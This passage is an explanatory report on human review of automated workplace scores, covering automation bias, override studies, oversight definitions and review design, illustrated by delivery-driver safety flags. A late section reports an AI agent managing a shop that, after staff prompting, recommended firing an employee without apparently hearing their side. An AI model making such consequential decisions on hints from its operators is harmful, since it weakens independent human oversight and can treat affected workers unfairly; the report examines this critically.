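### Why people accept wrong scores

A manager shows automation bias if she watches the footage, sees that the delivery driver's "phone" is a parcel scanner, and still confirms the software's flags for phone use because it is usually right. If she has seen only the driver's score and accepts it, she is uninformed, but she isn't showing automation bias because she has no contrary evidence to ignore.

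Radiologists are a good test of how reviewers use scores because they can see the evidence themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2023, found that the least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 45.5 per cent.

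In Durham, England, police used software to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to EDPS, frequently followed the software. That alone doesn't prove automation bias, because officers should agree with a tool that is right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the bias is hard to prove because someone first has to know what the unbiased decision would have been. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was wrong, but no comparable test shows whether a hiring decision was fair. In a safety review, footage can show that a manager wrongly accepted a phone flag, but not that she gave the score too much weight when deciding how much blame the driver deserved.

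Time pressure is one cause. A manager with 30 reviews to finish in an eight-hour day has 16 minutes for each, which is enough to read a list of flags but probably not to watch the clips, call the workshop and talk to the driver.

Rare errors also discourage careful checking. If each clip takes ten minutes to check and 49 out of 50 flags are correct, a manager will spend more than eight hours finding one mistake. After a few weeks of this, she may reasonably start to skim. Skimming is most dangerous with careful drivers, whose flags are much more likely to be false.

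Reviewers also face unequal blame. EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves to have been right. Suppose a manager overrides 100 low scores and is right about 95 of the drivers. If one of the other five causes a collision, investigators will find her name on the override. If she had confirmed all 100 scores, 95 drivers would have suffered unfairly, but probably nobody would have asked her to explain why. (The pressure can also run the other way. A manager who has nobody else to drive tomorrow's route has a reason to believe almost any excuse.)

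Telling people about automation bias doesn't seem to eliminate it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Explanations can make the bias worse, because they sometimes lead people to put more trust in a wrong recommendation.

A score can also distort a decision even when nobody defers to it. Green reports that in experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing. Similarly, a manager who sees a safety index may focus on how often the driver braked and give little thought to who sent the van out.

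### Employers who thought their managers decided

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at how employers use automated tools in recruitment. Most employers said the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

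The ICO illustrates this with a manager who sees each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. Her training taught her to review everyone. She reads the green candidates' answers first, looks at some of the ambers and barely glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the reds as solely automated, even though she clicked the button to reject them. A green candidate in the same round may get a real human decision.

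Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when applications piled up. The ICO also says that designing a tool does not count as human involvement in its decisions, because the design work happens long before anyone applies. By the same reasoning, a safety manager who helped decide how much hard braking counts toward the score has not, by doing so, reviewed the delivery driver's case.

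The finding concerns hiring, where a low score makes a recruiter less likely to consider an applicant. Safety reviews have an advantage here because a low score brings a driver to a manager's attention. Safety managers are most likely to overlook high scorers whose cameras missed something. But an employer with hundreds of low scorers, like a busy recruiter, has too many people to consider each one carefully. Its managers might discuss the drivers who scored 84 but confirm the suspensions of those who scored 60 without hearing their explanations.

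ICO does not report how many of the employers fell short, and it relied on evidence of their processes instead of checking whether managers' decisions were correct. It shows that people may believe they are deciding when they are not, but it does not show how often the scores they accepted were wrong.

### An experiment with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would resist a system that they knew could discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan.

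The applicants were real people. The researchers had earlier asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a small loan to repay. Professionals earned more if the person they "hired" had solved more sums, or if the person they "lent" to had repaid more.

About a third of the professionals chose without a model's advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

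The warning made no detectable difference. Professionals followed the generic model's advice in about 55 per cent of cases, as often as others followed the fair model's. With only two applicants to choose from, someone picking at random would agree with the advice roughly half the time, so the professionals were hardly following it blindly. But they did not prevent the generic model from discriminating.

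The payments gave the professionals some reason to follow the biased advice. In the researchers' own checks, the generic hiring model classified 91 per cent of applicants correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the fair one. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people can spot a mistake, but quite a realistic test of what they do when fairness costs their employer money. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the advice.

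The fair model reduced bias against women but not bias based on nationality. Before choosing, German professionals tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italian professionals tended to say they preferred Italians. Some then overrode the fair model to suit these preferences. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (European Commission, EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. A safety manager could likewise override a perfectly accurate index to excuse drivers he likes.

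### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90 per cent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then a doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the equation. The sociologist built it properly, but broken legs are too rare to include in a formula about cinema-going.

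The delivery driver's brake report resembles the broken leg because it is unusual and the formula doesn't account for it. But a broken leg makes it almost certain that the professor won't go out, while the report doesn't establish whether bad brakes caused any of the five hard stops. Other explanations resemble the broken leg even less. If a driver says he slept badly because his baby was ill, his manager may well believe him and sympathize, but a driver's tiredness is a reason to worry more about the braking.

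Meehl mostly favored the formulas. With Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and would be more accurate overall if they followed it. Exceptions are easy to find because nearly everyone has something unusual about them. Suppose 40 of 100 low-scoring drivers can point to an unusual circumstance, but it changes the right decision for only 5 of them. A manager who excuses all 40 avoids 5 mistakes and makes 35 new ones.

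A reviewer may also never find out that she wrongly excused a driver. Most of the drivers she wrongly excuses won't have a collision in the next few months, and each month without one will seem to confirm her judgement.

In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts with formulas at making predictions about health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews.

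The result about interviews suggests that talking to a driver doesn't always improve a decision. In a meeting the manager learns about the brakes, but she also notices whether the driver is nervous, likeable or good at arguing, and she may give these impressions too much weight. However, most of the predictions in these studies concerned a person's condition or future behaviour. A manager who asks whether the "phone" was a scanner is asking about a past event, and she can check the answer. The studies give her good reason to distrust her feeling that a driver will be safe from now on, but much less reason to ignore a scanner log.

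### Managers and judges who overrode a system

Field studies of overrides are mostly discouraging too. *Discretion in Hiring* (Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could override the ratings. New workers stayed about 15 per cent longer after the test was introduced. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions, for example by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available, hired workers who left sooner.

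This finding can be consistent with the ICO's complaint that recruiters hardly look at candidates rated red, although the two seem to clash. The ICO asks whether someone genuinely considered each applicant, while the economists asked whether departing from the test produced workers who stayed. A manager could read every red candidate's answers carefully and still agree with the test nearly every time. Length of service is also a narrow measure of a good hire, though it matters a lot in jobs with high turnover.

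Bail decisions are a harder test because judges know a good deal that an algorithm doesn't. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) developed methods to estimate how accurate each judge's overrides were, even though the outcomes for detained defendants are missing. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, and most of these did no better than chance.

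The other 10 per cent of judges outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that they did so because they were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

Many judges' overrides lean toward detention. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release people, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Unequal blame would explain much of the lean toward detention, because newspapers may report a violent crime by someone a judge released, but nobody reports on a detained person who would have caused no trouble if released.

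The same fear can therefore lead a cautious reviewer to make both errors, accepting a harsh recommendation even when the evidence is against it and overriding a lenient one even when it is right. If safety managers behave like this, they will tend to confirm low scores and distrust high ones, and adding a reviewer will make decisions harsher but no more accurate.

### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

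A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, led to a much more encouraging result. When someone phones the county to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to open an investigation, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs and displayed wrong scores.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

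The screeners didn't catch every error. The comparison also treats the corrected score as the standard, and a correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. But the screeners were experienced staff making real decisions, so this is better evidence about working life than an experiment with volunteers. Green acknowledges that they overrode many errors, but cites other research in which wrong algorithmic advice made experts' judgements worse.

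### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

The obvious explanation is that the screeners had extra information. They knew what the caller had said and could look at the family's records. The emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study also knew something that the patients' risk scores did not reflect, and the best 10 per cent of judges apparently did too.

But extra information can't be enough, because people who made worse decisions had it as well:

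| Reviewer | What they could know beyond the score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring managers | An interview with the applicant | More exceptions went with shorter service |
| Bail judges | The hearing and details of the case | 90% did worse than the algorithm when overriding it |
| Child-welfare screeners | The call and the family's records | They followed wrong scores less often than right ones |
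| Emergency doctors | The patient in front of them | They added information, but simple rules were right more often |

The kind of mistake probably matters too. In Allegheny County the software had miscalculated its inputs, so a screener might see a low score beside a long history of serious reports and have a specific reason to doubt it. The hiring test and the bail algorithm were working as intended, so a manager or judge could improve on them only by predicting a stranger's behaviour better than a formula built for that purpose, which people are usually bad at.

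If this explanation is right, overrides help most when they correct the record or add a fact to it, and do the most harm when they replace a sound prediction with a reviewer's impression. The studies weren't designed to test this explanation against others. The screeners may have been more skilled than the judges, or more willing to question the software.

The delivery driver's manager therefore has good reason to depart from the score if the scanner's log or the brake report supports her account. If he excuses her only because she seems conscientious, he is doing what the hiring managers did and would probably do better to trust the score.

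The manager also needs to know what the extra fact implies. Two managers could both find the brake report, and one might treat it as clearing the driver of everything while the other notices that it can't explain why she was handling a device at the wheel. The better judges seem to have shown the second manager's restraint.

### Whether better systems change the picture

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They found that people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. This average result falls short of what people often hope for, which is that the machine will apply the rules, the reviewer will handle whatever is unusual, and each will make up for the other's weaknesses. The losses came mainly in decision-making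 tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the averages describe how people worked with systems far weaker than those an employer can buy today. The last pattern may still suggest what to expect as systems improve. Suppose new camera software recognises phones so well that only 1 flag in 500 is false. A manager who second-guesses its labels from the same footage will probably introduce more errors than she removes. But the software still has no access to the maintenance log, so she remains as useful as before on questions about the brakes.

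Better software could also make automation bias worse. If 1 flag in 500 were false, a manager who checks ten clips a week would see about one mistake a year. It would take unusual discipline to keep watching each clip as carefully as the first, and the wrongly flagged driver would have to dispute a system that everyone at the depot had good reason to trust.

In a more recent experiment, reported by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Wiles and colleagues studied the effects of treating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as fellow employees. Treating agents this way shifted accountability away from people, lowered the quality of their reviews and led them to escalate more of the work for review. It didn't make them more willing to adopt AI. In a survey of 1,261 human-resources and finance managers, 31 per cent said they already described AI as a teammate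 or employee.

The same habit could easily develop in safety reviews, although the experiment wasn't about safety. If an employer introduces the scoring software as "your new colleague in the safety team", a manager may feel that someone has already looked into the driver's case.

### Rules that can protect a bad system

If people often accept wrong scores and override right ones, a rule that requires a human reviewer may do less than lawmakers expect. Green argues that such a rule can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 20 of which restrict solely automated decisions. These policies let an agency use an algorithm that would otherwise seem too risky, as long as a person oversees it. Since the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably, Green concludes that the oversight requirement gives false comfort and that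 flawed systems stay in use.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing people. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, so it required a written list of concerns with it and relied on judges' discretion. Green argues that if the court wouldn't allow the score without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with that oversight.

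He also criticises the idea that reviewers prove their independence by disagreeing often. Some official guidance warns that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too frequently. Suppose a system is right in 98 of 100 cases, and an employer expects managers to override 10 per cent of its recommendations to show that they are paying attention. A manager who finds both mistakes must still overturn 8 correct recommendations to reach the target. A low override rate is also ambiguous. A manager who overrides 2 per cent of scores might have found both mistakes, or might have stopped reading the cases and overridden the scores of two friends.

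There are good reasons to doubt part of Green's argument. In his own experiments with Yiling Chen, members of the public had much the same facts as the algorithm, so they had little chance to add anything. The study of the Allegheny screeners suggests that trained staff with their own sources can do better. Without a reviewer, there would also be nobody to hear about the brakes. Green doesn't propose simply removing people, and he accepts that research may improve oversight. His argument is strongest against an employer that knows its phone detection is poor and, instead of fixing it, points out that a manager signs every warning.

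Oversight can also shift the blame for a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the nearest human operator a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what went wrong.

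Green gives a similar example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false match from facial recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who attributed the failure to "a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. They had investigated badly, but the department had chosen to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

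A depot manager could end up in the same position. If the delivery driver wins a claim for unfair dismissal, her employer can say the manager should have watched the footage and called the workshop. The employer may leave out that it gave him 30 reviews that day, no access to the maintenance log and a bonus that depended on the depot's average score. If he had overridden the system and she had then hit someone, he would have been the obvious person to blame for that too.

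### An AI store manager that recommended a dismissal

In most of these cases people went along with a system or overruled it, but in San Francisco in 2026 people pushed one towards a decision and then approved it. In April, Andon Labs, an AI research company, put an AI agent named Luna in charge of a small shop, with $100,000 to spend and staff to hire. In August the company announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired anyone. The case concerned attendance, which is much easier to establish than careless driving.

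Andon Labs gave a less dramatic account than the headlines. Its blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), described a single event in which "we had to remind her to act". Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, but then lost track of it. Andon Labs staff prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".

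Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. A staff member told it that the employee had already received warnings, and after further prompting it agreed to dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had advised dismissing the employee in a conversation, which meant that a person had to do it.

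Accounts differ on what happened before the dismissal. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes months of escalating warnings and extra training, while The Star describes a manager that routinely forgave the lateness. The difference matters because the handbook treated a first written warning and a dismissal as separate steps. If Luna had no record of the earlier warnings, it relied on the employer's word that they had been given to justify the harsher penalty. Neither article reports whether anyone asked the employee why they were late.

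The dismissal may well have been fair. A co-worker told Pirate Wires that the employee had been unreliable, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human manager would have acted much sooner. But the company's review was hardly an independent check on Luna's judgement, because its staff had raised the issue, suggested what to consider and supplied a missing fact. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays included the same prompts, the results partly reflect how those models respond to hints from the company's staff.

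Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and was open about its part in the decision. A less open employer could use the same steps to escape blame. A manager who wanted the delivery driver gone could keep asking a system whether she was really the right fit until it recommended dismissal, and then sign the letter as the human reviewer.

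## How to design a review that can change the outcome

A manager who steers a system into recommending dismissal may have all the information, time and authority he needs, but his review can have only one result because he doesn't want to find out whether the driver did anything wrong. Other reviews fail because the reviewer never learns about the brakes, or learns about them but can't cancel the warning. These failures need different remedies, so it helps to start with what effective oversight requires.

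### Three definitions of effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. On their definition, a person oversees a system effectively if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what she could do about it.
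- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests.

The first three make someone morally responsible for the result. A depot manager with no access to the maintenance log may therefore bear little responsibility for missing the brake report, even if he signed the warning. Sterz and colleagues also rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A manager's power to cancel warnings is also a pseudo-option if head office quietly reinstates every warning he cancels.

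*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), starts with weapons but offers an account intended to apply more widely. Its *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons for acting, so that it would have behaved differently if those facts or reasons had been different. The paper describes image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The software did well on its photographs but tracked the wrong property, much as a safety index may track hard braking when the employer cares about carelessness.

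Their *tracing* condition requires that people can trace an outcome back to at least one human who helped design or operate the system. In one of their examples, a driver causes an accident after somebody has tampered with his brakes, and responsibility traces back to whoever tampered with them.

The Dutch data protection authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, March 2025) lists dozens of questions for organisations that have to set up a review. The questions cover people, technology and design, process, and governance, and include whether assessors have more information than the algorithm and how many cases they must decide each day. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the final version came out in July and covers the same themes.

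These approaches would disagree about some real reviews. Suppose an employer's software automatically deletes a phone flag whenever the scanner's log shows a parcel scan in the same second. The software tracks the facts on that point better than a tired manager would, and responsibility traces to the people who wrote the rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept this as human control, because they allow a system to track its designers' reasons. The Dutch authority would not count it as human intervention, because nobody considers the driver's case.

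Suppose a manager earns a bigger bonus when she upholds more warnings, but a second reviewer reliably corrects her. Her intentions don't fit her role, so she isn't an effective overseer on Sterz and colleagues' definition. The arrangement as a whole could still pass the tracking test, because a driver with a good explanation would escape the warning.

Tracking gives an employer the most useful test of a finished review, which is to ask whether changing one fact in the case would have changed the result. For example, would the decision have been different if the driver had never reported the brakes? If not, the four conditions can help the employer find out why, and the Dutch questions can help it decide what to repair.

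### Hearing the account before showing the score

A reviewer who opens a file and sees a risk score of 80 in red already has an opinion of the driver. The Dutch draft warns that a red score can imply guilt, and that people tend to hold on to the first reference point they see. Sterz and colleagues add that such an anchor makes people notice information that agrees with it.

The obvious remedy is to have the reviewer form a view before seeing the system's output. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for themselves seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, although people like the system less. The EDPS cites radiology, where some hospitals encourage doctors to judge an image before they see the software's suggestion.

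In a safety review, the reviewer could first get the footage and the time and place of each event, without the software's labels. She would hear the driver's account and write down a provisional finding before looking at the labels and the score. If she then changed her mind, the record would show when she did and what she had just seen.

Hiding the score from the reviewer achieves little if she knows that every driver she sees scored below 85. The Dutch draft suggests mixing in randomly chosen people the algorithm did not select. An employer could add one high-scoring driver for every nine low-scoring ones, which might also reveal dangerous driving that the automated system missed. The review should probably begin with the footage alone, because a meeting could needlessly worry a driver with a clean record.

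### Giving reviewers facts and the power to use them

The Dutch authority describes an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and an assessor who notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. She can find out about the appointment only if she can see his calendar or ask him, so an employer has to decide in advance which other records its reviewers can open.

The draft warns that too much data can overwhelm an assessor and that asking for more can be unpleasant for the person concerned. For a hard-braking flag, a reviewer probably needs the clip, the location, other drivers' flags on the same street, the van's maintenance log and the name of someone in the workshop. She doesn't need the driver's medical history unless the driver raises it.

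Reviewers can also have authority only on paper. In one of the draft's examples, a manager gets an alert about an employee's poor performance and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has ever told him how to correct the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves.

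Targets can also weaken human review. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data with welfare claims to find overpayments, and staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices. EDPS reports that many staff processed them without proper review, partly because management set targets for the number of notices.

A reviewer who can cancel a warning needs some protection when she does. Her pay shouldn't depend on how many warnings she upholds. If a driver she excused later has a collision, the employer should ask whether her decision was reasonable given the evidence she had. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, also recommends that operators be able to halt a whole system without risk of reprisal. A reviewer who finds that the system has mistaken a scanner for a phone five times in one morning could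 then suspend phone flags for the entire fleet.

Having no real choice may also make people less engaged. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and had less to do with the crash. This finding is about feelings, but a manager who thinks her answer makes no difference has little reason to call the workshop.

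Someone should still check a protected reviewer's work, because many people make decisions worse when they override a system. The Dutch draft would give assessors feedback on their accuracy without punishing them for mistakes.

### Recording reasons for both results

Written reasons let a driver challenge a decision and let other managers follow it, but requiring them can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who has to file a report only when she overrides the system may let a wrong output stand, especially if she struggles to put her doubts into words.

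The employer can remove this bias by asking reviewers to write the same amount whether they confirm the score or cancel the flag. A reviewer who confirms the score should give a specific reason, such as "The footage shows a lit phone in her right hand for six seconds at about 40 miles an hour", rather than just "Score confirmed". This takes no longer to write than a reason for cancelling the flag. The form should also list each of the driver's claims, such as one about the brakes, with a note of what the reviewer did to check it, so that unchecked claims are easy to see.

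### Planted cases and audits

The EDPS recommends testing people who oversee automated decisions in a similar way to airport security staff, who spend hours looking at harmless luggage. To keep those staff alert, some X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into the scans at unpredictable intervals and then tell the operator whether she caught them. The Dutch authority compares this kind of testing to mystery shopping.

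Suppose a reviewer checks 50 clips a week and one is mislabelled. If the employer adds five mislabelled clips, 6 of 55 are wrong, or about one in nine, and careful checking no longer seems pointless. The employer can also estimate what share of errors she catches, though a precise estimate takes time. If she catches 16 of the 20 clips added over four weeks, the estimate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 58 to 92 per cent.

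Most planted cases would test whether the reviewer watches the footage. An employer should also plant some in which every label is right but the explanation is in another record, such as a brake report in the maintenance log. These cases should use invented drivers so that nobody gets a real warning from a test. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, because the Dutch draft warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm.

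Audits of real past decisions need to include upheld penalties as well as reversals, even though the reversals may look like the exceptions. Suppose reviewers upheld 900 penalties last year and reversed 100. An audit of all the reversals finds that 20 were wrong. A second audit takes a random sample of 90 upheld penalties and finds that 9 were wrong, which suggests about 90 among the 900. By that estimate, the employer wrongly punished more than four times as many drivers as it wrongly excused. From the first audit alone, it would have concluded that its managers were too lenient.

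The EDPS suggests sampling a fixed share of decisions, for example 10 per cent, and including decisions with different outcomes. The auditor also needs fresh evidence, so she should call some of the drivers and the workshop. Because an audit comes after the penalty, the employer needs a way to reopen a case and repay lost wages.

For serious decisions, including disciplinary proceedings, the EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person review the case independently, with an agreed way of settling disagreements. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors independently, both will miss only 4 per cent. But reviewers who see the same incomplete file will tend to miss the same errors. It may be better for one to talk to the driver while the other goes to the workshop.

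### What a better screen can and can't fix

Most studies of oversight last about an hour, but in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students were using. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour.

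The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but they soon described the task as boring and "like a chore". They didn't know whether their comments had any effect. For most of the study they had none, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before using them. The lecturer used them to adjust the assistant only once.

After the first two months, the researchers changed the interface. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read and a page where they could share interesting ones with each other. They could also receive comments on their feedback and send messages to students. These changes made the work more varied and sociable, but the tutors were still unsure whether the work mattered.

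They also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves. One noticed that he had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard for the assistant's behaviour and show people where they disagree about it, but somebody still has to decide what that standard should be.

The study included only eight tutors, they used the new interface for only about three weeks, and nobody's job depended on their comments. Safety managers may find their work more meaningful because they meet the people it affects. Still, two of the problems seem likely to recur. A manager who cancels a flag should hear whether the score changed and whether anyone repaired the van. Before managers start reviewing scanner cases, the employer has to decide whether scanning a parcel in a rolling van is a driver's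 fault when the route leaves no time to park, or each manager will make up their own rule.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that designers may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions.

### Contestability by design

*Contestability by design* means building the ability to challenge a decision into the system from the start, rather than just printing an email address for appeals at the bottom of a warning. A driver can then see what the system recorded, dispute a particular part of it and get a correction.

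The delivery driver's review would begin with a notice showing all seven flags, each with its clip, its effect on her score and a space for her reply. As soon as she disputes a flag, the system would save the footage before the camera records over it, and the employer would hold back any penalty. Her reply would go to someone who can change the label, and the software would then recalculate every score that used it.

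A successful challenge should also help workers who never made one. If the delivery driver proves that the software mistook her scanner for a phone, the employer can search for other phone flags that coincide with a parcel scan. It may find forty, mostly for drivers who didn't challenge them because they assumed nobody would listen. EDPS recommends using complaints this way to find blind spots, and telling the people who complained what changed as a result.

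### Six hundred flags and three reviewers

Suppose a company's vehicles produce 600 flags a day and its three reviewers each spend seven hours a day reviewing them. That is 21 hours in total, or 2.1 minutes per flag, which is enough time to watch a short clip and press a button.

A reviewer who talks to the driver, opens a log and writes down her reasons might need 20 minutes per case. At that rate, the three reviewers can hear 63 cases a day. If each of the day's 600 flags were a separate case, 537 would go unheard. Hearing all 600 would take 200 hours of work a day, or 29 reviewers.

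The company can reduce the number of cases by grouping flags by driver. With seven flags to a case, 600 flags become about 86 cases. At 20 minutes per case, these would need just over four reviewers, though a case with seven flags will often take longer. The company can also remove the most common errors at their source. If the software mislabels scanners in 150 of the daily flags, fixing it will save more time than hiring another reviewer. The EDPS checklist says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly shouldn't be in use.

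The company should limit the number of penalties to the number of cases it can hear. If it can hear 63 in a day, it shouldn't punish a 64th driver that day. It can still use the unheard flags to identify a dangerous junction or a type of van that brakes badly, or to decide when to send drivers a general reminder. Reviewers should first hear the cases with the most at stake for a driver or for public safety, plus a few chosen at random.

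The checklist also recommends a maximum workload per shift. The Dutch authority does not name an ideal time per case because that depends on the decision, but twenty minutes is too short for a dismissal.

### How airlines ask pilots what happened

Airliners record far more than delivery vans do, in some cases over 2,000 different measurements. American airlines can choose to run programmes that analyse these data to find dangers before they cause an accident. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), which the US aviation regulator, the FAA, still lists as active guidance, explains how to run one.

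Software searches the recordings for events, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute on approach, and hides details that could identify the crew. A team of airline and pilot representatives then checks whether each event was a real problem. For example, the software may correctly detect that a plane strayed from the radio beam that guides it to a runway, when the crew was deliberately switching to a parallel runway and nothing went wrong.

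Sometimes the team can't tell what happened without asking the crew. A *gatekeeper*, usually a working captain chosen by the pilots' association, has a limited time to look up who was flying and can then talk to them. Nobody can start such an inquiry without the gatekeeper's agreement. The *Template agreement for FDAP* from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, makes the gatekeeper the only team member who can link data to a crew, and calls for someone with good people skills.

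The pilots have reason to answer honestly. Under federal rules the regulator does not use data from an approved programme to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines generally make their pilots a similar promise about discipline, with exceptions that vary by agreement.

The evidence on the programme's results is thinner than its reputation suggests. In 2004 the FAA predicted that wide use could significantly reduce accident rates. It also reported that combined data from many flights had been more useful for finding the causes of systemic problems than detailed data from one flight. ALPA, a union of more than 80,000 pilots, supports the regulator's continued oversight of these programmes. Its support shows that people under surveillance can come to accept it, but not that surveillance prevents crashes. Any effect on accidents would be hard to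 isolate, because accidents were already rare and airlines were changing many other things at the same time.

A delivery company could also use a gatekeeper. A respected driver could call the colleague who braked hard five times, hear about the school and the brakes, and tell the depot to inspect the van without giving her name. But her name would be easy to guess in a depot with one driver per route. Many drivers also have no association to choose a gatekeeper or enforce the promise.

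The larger problem is that this arrangement avoids disciplinary decisions instead of improving them. If the gatekeeper learned that a driver texts at the wheel every day, the employer might have no right to act on it. A company could limit the protection to ordinary braking and following-distance flags and send a few serious events, listed in advance, to a formal hearing. Drivers would then know whether a given conversation was protected.

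### What the Teamsters negotiated at UPS

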